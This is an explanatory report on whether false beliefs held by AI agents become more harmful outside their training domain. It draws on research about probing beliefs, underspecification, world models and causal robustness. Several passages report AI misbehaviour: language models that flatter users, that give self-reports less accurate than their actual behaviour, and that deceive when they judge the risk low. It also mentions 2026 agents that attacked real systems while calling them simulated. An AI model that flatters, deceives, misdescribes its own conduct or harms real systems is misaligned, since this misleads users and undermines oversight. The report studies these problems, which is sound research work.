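# Whether errors in an AI agent's beliefs become more dangerous outside its training domain

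## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold a false belief, and to leave its training domain?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, based on what it observes. Examples include a program that steers a character through a video game, and a language model that reads a user's request, runs commands on a computer and looks at the results before running more. Developers train such systems by letting them act, scoring the outcomes and adjusting their internal numbers so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Language models also go through an earlier stage, in which they learn to predict text. An agent's training domain is the set of situations, tasks and consequences it meets during training. People then use the agent elsewhere, and a difference between the situations of training and those of use is called a distribution shift. After such a shift, an agent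 can still hold false beliefs from training, including some that did no harm there.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts the effects of events, including the agent's own actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses one causal model for the environment and another for the agent's beliefs about it. Its running example is a weather reporter, an AI that reads measurements from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. The reporter's answer is truthful if it matches the environment and honest if it matches the reporter's own best guess, so the reporter can be honest but wrong when the two models differ.

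In this report, a belief is information in an agent that guides its actions as if it were true, whether or not the agent states it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, similarly define belief in people as typically disposing them to act as if a claim were true. Philosophers disagree about whether software can believe anything in the full sense. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that the older literature mostly counted chess computers as believers only on theories that tie belief closely to behaviour, and that language models challenge this assumption. We can assess the danger without settling this disagreement, because an agent that wipes a disk after relying on false information destroys the data whether or not that information counts as a belief.

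Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best available policy would. If the best policy would have earned 100 points and the agent earns 70, its regret is 30. An agent can hold a false belief and have no regret, as long as the belief never leads it to a worse action.

### How to tell what an agent believes

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if ascribing that belief makes sense of what the system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) associates this view chiefly with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used the idea to test language models. They gave the models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. They asked 16 questions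 about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Then they checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the strongest models, it ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. It did much worse for weak models, so ascribing beliefs to them explains less of their behaviour.

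Researchers can also look for beliefs in a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer. They do this with a probe, a separate model trained to read some fact from those numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn that a successful probe may have found something other than belief. Probes from an earlier project told true sentences from false ones more than 80% of the time on common facts, but only 40 to 60% of the time once the sentences included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use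 it in producing its output. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these conditions to large models and found strong accuracy but only moderate coherence. They also found evidence of use, since shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did.

Asking the system directly takes less work than inferring its belief from its other answers, and it works surprisingly well. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a single stated probability from the best models had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers. But a stated probability can leave out some of what the model had to go on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely it was that a patient had a given condition and, in a separate conversation, what they would do about it.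 The decisions carried some information about who was ill that the stated probabilities lacked, though not much in the strongest models. Models' answers about themselves are less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' accounts of their own behaviour with what they then did. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own answers, which also tended to be flattering.

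The methods can disagree because none of them observes the belief directly. Behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs (a person who leaves the umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or may like getting wet), and also on skill in using what one knows. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. The street map they reconstructed from the network's routes was incoherent, and they concluded that the network was far from having learned the city. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the network and found an accurate map. For 99.4% of intersections they could read off the exact set of legal turns. The network failed at tracking the taxi's position, mostly deep into long rides with the destination still far off, a condition that training had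 almost never included. An observer who saw only the routes would have ascribed a false belief about the streets, when the error concerned the taxi's position.

Internal evidence has a different weakness, since a model can hold information without using it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that had to fetch a key and pass a locked door in a small grid. They decoded its beliefs about its situation from its activations and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then used those inferred values to compute how much worse each move was than the best move under the decoded belief. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though the decoded belief had become vaguer. In three failures given as illustrations, the model correctly reported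 that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway. The measure takes the agent's belief as given, so an agent that acts perfectly on a confident false belief has zero loss, however badly the action turns out in the real environment.

An agent's statements are actions too, and training shapes them as it shapes any other action. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honest reports, even if all the feedback in training is correct. An agent that says whatever its evaluator would accept looks just like an honest agent until it meets a question that the evaluator gets wrong. A stated belief is therefore evidence, sometimes very good evidence, about what guides an agent, but an agent may state one belief and act on another. This matters for the 2026 incidents in which language-model agents attacked real systems while describing them as simulated, because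 the agents may not have been acting on that description.

### Costless errors and domain-bound beliefs

A harmless error is a belief that is already false in the training domain but changes no outcome there. For example, an office worker might think that the dial on the wall controls the heating. In many office buildings the dial does nothing, and a central system keeps the rooms at a steady temperature. The worker turns it up on cold mornings, feels warmer and comes to no harm. But one winter weekend the worker leaves delicate samples in the room, with the dial turned up to protect them, and the central system shuts down on Friday night. The samples freeze, even though the belief is no more false than before.

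A domain-bound belief is true in the training domain and false outside it. The California Department of Public Health warned in 2026 that people new to the state may take poisonous local mushrooms for safe ones from their home country. "Mushrooms that look like this are good to eat" was true where the forager learned it, and years of meals supported it. The stakes are not small: Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, in *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings*, report 39 cases of poisoning with amatoxins, which can destroy the liver, in an outbreak in Northern California between November 2025 and March 2026. (Not all of those patients need have been newcomers; the department adds that experienced foragers make the mistake as well.)

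The distinction affects where testing can reveal each error. Anyone with a thermometer could find the office worker's error inside the building by turning the dial and waiting. The forager's belief about mushrooms is correct in the forager's home country, so no experiment there would reveal the error.

An error that doesn't affect the outcome can still be a false belief if it changes what the agent does. The office worker's false belief leads to turning the dial, even though the outcome stays the same. Herrmann and Levinstein come close to denying this when they argue that if a model's misrepresentations make no difference to its performance, interpreters gain little by calling them beliefs. That seems right for a misrepresentation that wouldn't guide action in any setting. The taxi network is a subtler case. It sometimes mistakes one intersection for another, but it represents intersections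 with the same legal turns in similar ways, so the turn it picks is usually legal at both. The mistake changes the network's computation, but it affects whether the move is legal only when the network confuses two intersections with different exits.

### Ways of leaving the training domain

"Outside the training domain" covers several different kinds of change. The weather reporter may meet new inputs, such as reports from a hotter country where the temperature averages 20°C instead of the 10°C of training. The thermometers work as before, and only the readings are unusual. It may also meet new rules of cause and effect. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" in a gale. That reading looks normal, since training included calm days, but it no longer depends on the wind. Friedl and colleagues represent both changes as interventions, meaning that part of the world is set from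 outside rather than merely observed.

The agent may also face a new task. For example, someone might ask whether the sun was shining, though the station has no instrument for sunshine. Or the reports and questions may stay the same while the stakes change, because a harbour master starts using the answers to decide whether ferries sail.

New inputs or new rules can make a true but domain-bound belief false. A new task or new stakes usually won't, unless the belief is about the task or the stakes, such as the belief that nothing the agent does has real consequences. But they can make the agent rely on a belief it never had to use before, or make a previously harmless error harmful. A move into real use may well bring all these changes at once. A coding agent that goes from a practice environment to a company's servers finds unfamiliar files, commands that work differently, requests that no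 one made in training, and owners who need their data.

### What makes an error dangerous

The danger of an error, understood as the loss to expect from it, has three factors: the chance that the error changes an action, the loss if it does, and the chance that nobody catches it in time. One multiplies them:

expected loss = chance of a changed action × loss × chance that nobody catches it

The loss in the middle of the formula is the average over the cases that nobody catches. If larger losses are easier to notice, the uncaught mistakes may be the less harmful ones. The formula also counts only losses caused by the false belief. An agent whose beliefs are all accurate can still do harm, for instance through goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training signal was correct.

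Suppose an agent that tidies up computers believes it can restore any file it deletes. Because of this belief, it deletes files in 20% of its tasks, where a better-informed agent would move them aside. It starts out in a test environment, where the belief is already false. But nobody needs the files there, and the developers bring them back by resetting the environment after every task, so the expected loss is $0 whether or not anyone monitors the agent. The developers then move the agent to a live system, where it has the same belief and deletes files just as often. A deletion there costs the owner $10,000 if nobody catches it before the file is permanently lost, which happens one time in ten. The expected loss is now 0.2 × $10,000 × 0.1, or $200 per task.

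One could also describe the belief as "whatever I delete will come back". The resets make this belief true in the test environment, so it counts as domain-bound rather than as a harmless error. The total harm is the same under either description, but the two differ on whether a careful tester could have found the problem before the move.

The factors can also change separately. If a person reviews deletions on the live system and only one in a hundred gets past, the expected loss drops from $200 to $20. If only 1% of live tasks lead the agent to attempt a deletion, it is $10 even with the weaker checks. Both figures are still above the starting point of zero. A costless error has no expected loss in training by definition, and neither does a domain-bound belief, which is not yet an error there. By this measure, a new domain can only raise the expected loss from either one or leave it at zero.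 An error that already caused losses in training can become more or less dangerous.

The claim that errors become more dangerous outside the training domain has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, every false belief has a higher expected loss after every shift to a new domain. A single error that stays harmless or becomes less harmful in a new domain is enough to refute this. In the weak form, errors tend to become more dangerous, given the errors that trained agents actually have and the shifts they actually meet. "Tend to" can mean that most errors get worse or that the average loss rises, and one can happen without the other. For example, the average loss can rise if nine errors in ten become slightly less harmful outside the training domain but the tenth erases a company's records.

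## Why can a false belief survive training without doing harm?

If a false belief makes an agent act worse during training, the agent's score drops, and further training tends to weaken the belief or stop the agent from acting on it. A false belief that changes no outcome doesn't affect the score, so the score provides no signal for correcting it. The errors left at the end of training are therefore mostly ones that do little harm in the training domain. Because that harm is already close to zero, moving the agent to another domain can increase it a lot but can hardly reduce it.

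To illustrate this selection argument with invented numbers, suppose an untrained agent has 100 false beliefs. In the training domain, 50 of them each lower its score by 10 points and the rest have no effect, for a total loss of 500 points. Training removes 45 of the harmful ones, which leaves 55 false beliefs and a total loss of 50 points. The developers then move the agent to a domain where each false belief has an even chance of lowering the score by 10 points, regardless of its effect in the training domain. The expected total loss there is 275 points, so the average loss per surviving false belief rises from just under 1 point to 5. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, in which a group picked for extreme results on one measure tends to be less extreme on another.

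The training was still worthwhile, because without it the agent's expected loss in the new domain would have been 500 points. The argument compares one trained agent in two domains, so it doesn't show that training made the agent more dangerous.

### What the argument assumes

The example depends on the new domain being about as demanding as the old one but differing in which errors matter. If each belief had only a 2% chance of losing the agent 10 points after the move, the expected total loss would be 11 points, less than the 50 it was losing in training. If the same beliefs mattered as before, the total loss would stay at 50.

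The argument also depends on training having removed most of the harmful errors. A short training run, or a network too small for its task, can leave seriously harmful errors in place, and those may well become less harmful in a new domain. The argument also depends on the score covering the harms people care about. If an agent leaks private data while earning full marks, its error does damage from the start without lowering its score.

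Training can also remove false beliefs that don't lower the score an agent gets for its actions. Learning to predict text, for example, penalizes a language model for wrongly predicting which mushrooms are poisonous, even though nobody eats any. Correcting a belief that affects the agent's score may also correct a related one that doesn't, if the network uses the same mechanism for both.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument is about averages over many errors and many possible moves to new domains. The office worker who believes that a dial that does nothing controls the heating can move to another centrally heated building and be just as comfortable. To predict that a particular move will do harm, we would also need to know which false beliefs the agent has and whether its new tasks depend on them.

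### Equal test scores, different behaviour

If two beliefs earn the same score, training could end with either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh test data from the training domain. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting state. They found this problem in systems that classify images, process text and predict illness.

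The simplest case in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so both fit the early data. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be ill at once at the peak, while the second implies less than 5%. A forecaster with the wrong pair has a false belief about the disease that does no harm in the first weeks but does a great deal once a hospital uses it to plan its beds. In the paper's simulations, the initial guess for D determined which pair the fitting procedure chose, and two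 fits to the same early data could predict peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones. They also trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of these copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the camera types used in training, but their reliability differed markedly for a camera type not used in training.

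The wider spread in accuracy is the evidence for underspecification, because if the new domain alone caused the errors, identically trained copies should fail in the same way. The drop in average accuracy could simply mean that pixelated pictures are hard. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around suspicious spots. "Ink means cancer" is a domain-bound belief, because the ink was a real clue in training and the best-scoring model would use it. With underspecification, a model that would have worked in other domains scores just as well in training, but the training procedure may return a different one.

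Developers can test for a change in conditions and choose a model that works under it, often without losing any ordinary accuracy, but only if they know what kind of change to expect. These systems only make predictions, so how much harm an error does depends on how someone uses the prediction.

### World models that only get the values right

For agents that plan with a world model, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors make no difference. They describe an environment by its rewards and by the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A planner can compute it by repeating one step, the Bellman update:

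new v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ × v(s′) ]

Here v is the current estimate of value, s is the current state, a is the action the policy picks, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of value estimates if they produce the same update for every policy and estimate in those sets. As long as the agent plans only with those policies and estimates, its model can be wrong about everything else without making its plans worse.

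Suppose a delivery robot's world model predicts that the left lift goes to the third floor and the right lift to the fourth, when the reverse is true. If reaching either floor is worth 10 points and the discount factor γ is 0.9, taking either lift is worth 9 points both in the model and in the building, so the mistake doesn't reduce the robot's reward. Then the robot gets a new job in which every parcel goes to the fourth floor and reaching the third is worth nothing. It takes the right lift, expecting 9 points, but arrives at the third floor and gets none.

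Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as one adds policies and value estimates. Once all of them are included, only the true model remains, provided the agent can represent it. The set can shrink slowly. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the table of transition probabilities has 360 free numbers. By their formula, checking a model against two policies and five value estimates can leave as many as 300 of those numbers undetermined, while four policies and ten estimates, all independent of one another, determine them all. An agent that has to do well at many different things can therefore have fewer harmless errors. Theorems about causal models support the same point in a different way.

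Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage. A small model can't capture everything, so it should capture what matters for the task. In their experiments, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict every transition, especially when the models were small. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), likewise criticises older methods for modelling irrelevant parts of the environment. So developers can have good reasons to build agents whose world models contain errors that don't hurt their performance on the task.

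MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, learns a world model of roughly this kind. The model predicts rewards, values and the program's own choice of moves, but never has to predict the next board or screen. He, Moerland and colleagues tested how accurate such a model is in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. Starting from situations an agent reached in its normal play, they tried every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) and compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

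The environment was the same throughout, so an agent can reach the less accurate parts of its world model just by acting unusually. Even for the agent's usual behaviour, the model was not fully value equivalent, since its errors grew as it predicted further ahead. Those errors did limited harm because MuZero's search favours moves that its policy already rates highly, and the model is most accurate about those. When He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It still worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than search with a perfect model. For these tests they also replaced MuZero's learned estimates of long-run value with random play inside the model. This makes the search depend on the model more than it normally would, so the full program might suffer less from losing the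 policy's guidance.

### Beliefs that experience does not correct

In what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone does what seems best given their beliefs, and those beliefs match everything they observe but may be false about actions they don't take. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, trace the concept to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 1993 work, among others. For example, a commuter takes the motorway every day, which takes 30 minutes, and believes the back road would take 90, when it would really take 40. The belief does no harm until the motorway closes and the commuter takes a 60-minute detour instead of the back road.

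If the back road took only 20 minutes, the false belief would make the commuter lose 10 minutes every day, and the commuter still wouldn't find out. The selection argument therefore has a gap, because however much regret an error causes, training can only correct it if the agent sometimes does the thing it is wrong about. Reinforcement learning usually includes some random exploration for this reason.

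Exploration doesn't solve the problem for an agent whose possible models all miss the truth. Esponda and Pouzo call such an agent misspecified, and they define a Berk-Nash equilibrium by two conditions. The agent's behaviour must be the best available given its belief, and its belief must be the model that best fits the data its own behaviour produces. They measure the misfit of a model θ by

K(θ) = sum over actions x of σ(x) × average of ln[ Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ]

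where σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of result y after that action, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability according to the model. The misfit is zero if the model is right about every action the agent takes, and actions it never takes have no weight at all. A change in behaviour changes the weights, which can change the belief and then the behaviour again. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

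One of their examples is a shop with a monopoly that can charge a price of 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenues of 68 and 20. The shop correctly assumes that average sales equal a − b × price. The true values of a and b are 42 and 4, but the shop considers only values of a between 33 and 40 and values of b between 3 and 3.5. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting model has a = 40 and b = 3. That model predicts a revenue of 100 at the high price, so the shop raises its price. If it always charges 10, every model that fits predicts more revenue at the low price, so it cuts the price again. In the only equilibrium, the shop charges 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and 10 on the other, and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, which predicts the same revenue at both prices.

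In that equilibrium the shop earns about 66.7 on average, only 2% less than the best possible 68. Now suppose each unit starts to cost the shop 1 to make. The shop still believes what it did before, so it expects a profit of about 33 from the low price and 60 from the high price, and it charges the high price of 10. In fact the low price would bring a profit of 34, and the high price brings 18. The false belief used to cost the shop 2% of its revenue, but now it cuts profit almost in half, at least until new sales change the belief.

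Whether a false belief does harm can depend on its exact form. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker pays a tax whose rate rises with income but believes that the rate is constant. One version of the worker estimates the rate from how the tax bill changes as income changes. That estimate is right for the worker's current income, so the worker chooses the best level of effort. But the same belief would understate the tax on a job at three times the pay, so the worker could misjudge an offer of one. The other version of the worker mistakes the average rate for the rate on additional income. This makes extra work look better paid than it is, so the worker does too much of it.

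The overworked taxpayer loses something every year, and more experience of the same kind doesn't help, because none of the beliefs they consider fits the tax bills better. Harmful errors can survive training for the same reason. The selection argument therefore holds only if the agent can represent the truth, or something close enough to it.

### Sycophancy and deception in language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to language models. They begin with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In their model an agent talks to users who are wrong about something, and it can either agree with them or correct them. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H, and the agent tries to win approval. It describes its users with a single number, θ: agreement wins approval with probability θ,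 and correction with probability 1 − θ. So it cannot represent users who usually like both, or neither. If the agent agrees in a fraction π of its replies, the best-fitting value is

θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

θ* is the share of replies that seem to show that users like agreement, which includes both agreements they approved of and corrections they disliked. The agent prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5.

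Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees arrives at θ* = 0.6. It infers that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing and gets 0.3 fewer approvals per reply than it would by correcting. An agent that always corrects arrives at θ* = 0.1 and keeps correcting. If users approve of less than half of either kind of reply, each habit leads the agent to infer that the other would do better, so it switches back and forth. Honesty is the only lasting outcome if users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreements. An agent that could represent the two rates separately, and knew them, would be honest whenever corrections won approval more often than agreements. Xu and colleagues get the same results for hallucination by replacing agreement with fluent falsehood and correction with truth.

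In the analysis of deception, honesty earns 10 points, successful deception earns 100, and failed deception loses 100, so deception is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 45%. The agent's estimate of that chance must fall within a fixed range, and after trying deception it settles on the value in the range closest to the truth. If the highest value in the range is 10% and the true chance is 90%, the agent expects to gain 80 points from each deception but loses 80 on average, and further failures can't raise its estimate. If the whole range lies above 45%, the agent stays honest. If the range includes values on both sides of 45%, an honest agent may stay honest, but it never tests its belief about the risk, so it could still adopt an optimistic belief that would justify deception.

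Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT series, released in 2024 and 2025. To test for sycophancy, they gave the models false statements, such as that the earth is flat, over 50 rounds for each of 100 combinations of approval rates. They told the models to maximise a satisfaction score and showed them the last ten rounds. The results broadly matched the theory. The models rarely agreed with false statements when users mostly approved of corrections and mostly disapproved of agreement. Their behaviour varied much more from run to run when users liked both responses, and they switched most often when users liked neither.

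However, a much simpler rule that needs no model of users would produce a similar pattern. An agent that repeats whatever just won approval and switches after disapproval will also switch often if both approval rates are low and rarely if both are high. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the language models described users by a single number. Also, a model that can write about users who enjoy both flattery and frankness can presumably represent such users.

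The deception experiment has a more serious weakness. Xu and colleagues used prompts to create an overconfident, a pessimistic and an undecided version of each model. The overconfident versions deceived almost every time, even when failure was certain, and the pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. But the overconfident prompt included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", which is close to telling the model to persist after failing. The pessimistic prompt also made safety the model's highest priority, which changed its goal as well as its belief.

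In both experiments, the models learned only within a conversation, from a record of ten rounds, and their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, did not change. The theory describes what an agent believes after a very large amount of data. The mathematics shows how a false belief could survive training even when it is harmful. To find out whether real models acquire such beliefs, researchers would have to train a model's weights under one set of approval rates, then change the rates and see whether further training corrected the false belief.

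## Must a wrong model of causes fail under some change?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which brought their risk below average. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatics home, those patients would have lost the care that made the rule true.

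The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death is a domain-bound belief, and ordinary testing supports it. Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues trained new models on 9,847 patients from one of its datasets and tested them on another 4,352. The most accurate model learned the rule again. The test patients came from the same records, so those with asthma had presumably received the same prompt care, and a model without the rule would have predicted their deaths less accurately.

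The rule never harmed anyone, because the researchers noticed it. They assumed that their neural networks, which were more accurate than the readable rules, had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma data, but they worried about similar errors that nobody had found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. So they chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a visible weight, which let them correct the weight for asthma by hand. The 2015 model also treated chest pain and chronic lung disease as signs of lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that aggressive treatment explains this too.

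Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on its use. An insurer needs only a correlation to predict how many asthmatics will die given the care they normally get, and the rule helps with that. But a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know what causes what. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

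### The Lucas critique

Economists had met the same problem in the 1970s. Their statistical models of the economy forecast the next few quarters well, but also implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that success in short-term forecasting was no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a new policy. The equations described how people had behaved given their expectations at the time, and a new policy would change those expectations and therefore their behavior. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique.

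Lucas's first example is consumer spending. In the theory he uses, people spend a fixed share of what they take to be their permanent income and ignore temporary ups and downs. Suppose the share is 90% and half of the variation in incomes is temporary. An economist who compares spending with income will find that spending rises by an average of 45 cents for each extra dollar of income, since only half of the variation affects spending. That figure gives good forecasts as long as incomes keep varying in the same way. But if the government permanently cuts taxes by $100 a year and people recognise the cut as permanent, they will spend $90 more a year, twice the $45 forecast.

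The hospital records and the economic data each contained a pattern that depended on people's decisions. Acting on the pattern could change those decisions and therefore the pattern.

### A bet on X and Y

A small betting game shows exactly what goes wrong. X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and they agree 90% of the time. An agent sees X and may bet on the value of Y. It wins 1 point if it is right, loses 3 if it is wrong, and gets 0 if it abstains. If it bets that Y equals X, it earns on average

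0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur 45% of the time, and the two mixed pairs each occur 5% of the time, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The agent therefore can't learn which causal model is right from any amount of such data, and it doesn't need to know as long as nobody interferes with X or Y.

Now suppose that Y causes X, but the agent believes that X causes Y. Someone then starts setting X by tossing a fair coin, and tells the agent. Y no longer affects X, so the two agree only half the time, and the bet earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average. Because the agent believes that X causes Y, it expects them to agree as often as before. It therefore still expects to earn 0.6 on average and keeps betting.

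If someone sets Y by a coin toss instead, X still follows Y, so the bet is just as good as before. But the agent believes the coin toss has broken the link between X and Y, so it abstains and misses the 0.6.

| Change | Average result of betting | What the agent expects from betting | What the agent does | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | Bets | 0 |
| A coin sets X | −1 | 0.6 | Bets | 1 |
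| A coin sets Y | 0.6 | −1 | Abstains | 0.6 |

The agent's error about the direction of cause is costless in the original game and has positive regret under either change.

### What Richens and Everitt proved

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that something like this happens in nearly every decision problem of a certain type. In their main theorem, an agent keeps its regret at or below some level δ under a large set of changes to its environment. They show that an observer who knows the agent's payoffs could then work out an approximately correct causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. When δ is zero, the model is exact. When δ is small, the largest possible error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. The theorem assumes the following:

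- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. A bet or a diagnosis normally meets this condition, and a medical treatment doesn't.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves. If abstaining were always best, an agent could do perfectly without knowing anything.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of "local" interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, for example by fixing its value or by flipping 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. A mixture picks one of several such interventions at random.
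- The agent knows which change has taken place.

The theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's payoff, including those that influence it only as clues the agent sees. An agent can be wrong about any other variable and lose nothing under any change. There are also rare exceptions among the variables that do influence the payoff, so Richens and Everitt say the result holds for "almost all" decision problems. For example, a variable might change how widely the payoff varies but leave its average exactly the same, and an agent that cares only about the average never needs to know about that variable. Such cases depend on an exact balance, so an environment picked at random has zero probability of being one of them.

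Their proof works by gradually mixing one intervention with another and watching for the point at which the agent's choice switches. The betting game can show how. Suppose again that Y causes X. In a fraction f of the rounds a coin sets X, and the agent knows f but can't tell which rounds these are. Betting then earns on average

(1 − f) × 0.6 + f × (−1) = 0.6 − 1.6f

An agent with the right model bets until f reaches 0.375 and abstains after that. An agent that has the direction right but thinks X and Y normally agree only 80% of the time expects a payoff of 0.2 − 1.2f, so it stops betting at about 0.167. An agent that believes X causes Y never stops betting. The value of f at which an agent stops therefore shows both the direction of cause and the strength of the link in the model it acts on.

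The same calculation shows why low regret requires an accurate model. If the agent's regret never exceeds 0.016, it must switch at a point where betting is worth between −0.016 and 0.016, that is, between f = 0.365 and f = 0.385. An agent that switches in that range believes the agreement rate is between 89.4% and 90.7%, so its belief is within about 0.7 percentage points of the true rate. If its regret can be as high as 0.032, the believed rate can be anywhere from 88.8% to 91.3%, a range about twice as wide. Richens and Everitt ran the full procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables to measure how the accuracy of the recovered model depends on the agent's regret.

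The paper illustrates the theorem with a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them and has to judge their risk from symptoms and history. To do this well for many different treatments, the doctor must know how each treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A doctor who had learned only that asthmatics with pneumonia tend to survive would misjudge their risk in a ward that had given them no special care.

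### From low regret to wrong models

The theorem starts from low regret and concludes that the model is accurate. To find out what happens to an inaccurate model, we can turn it around. Write γ(δ) for the largest error that the theorem allows when regret is at most δ:

If regret is at most δ under every change, the error in the model is at most γ(δ).

This is logically equivalent to its contrapositive:

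If the error in the model is more than γ(δ), regret is more than δ under at least one change.

If the theorem's assumptions about the decision problem hold, a sufficiently wrong model of causes must fail under some change. The model here is the one an observer could work out from the agent's choices. If the agent always takes the action that its own world model ranks highest, the two models are the same, and the conclusion applies to its beliefs. The theorem doesn't apply to false information that the agent has in its network but doesn't act on.

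Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find a policy with low regret under any known change. For small errors in the model, the regret grows in proportion to the error. A slightly wrong model therefore leads to regret that is small relative to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, but that gap can be very large. If the worst outcome is a loss of $10 million, an error of 0.1 percentage points in its probability shifts the expected loss by $10,000.

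### What the theorem leaves open

The contrapositive implies that some change would be harmful but doesn't identify which one. It covers many changes that no one would ever make, such as reversing every patient's recorded sex without changing their bodies. Someone who reads the asthma rule and knows how the hospital works can guess which change would make it dangerous. If an error is hidden in a neural network, developers may have no such rule to read and may be unable to guess which change would make the error dangerous.

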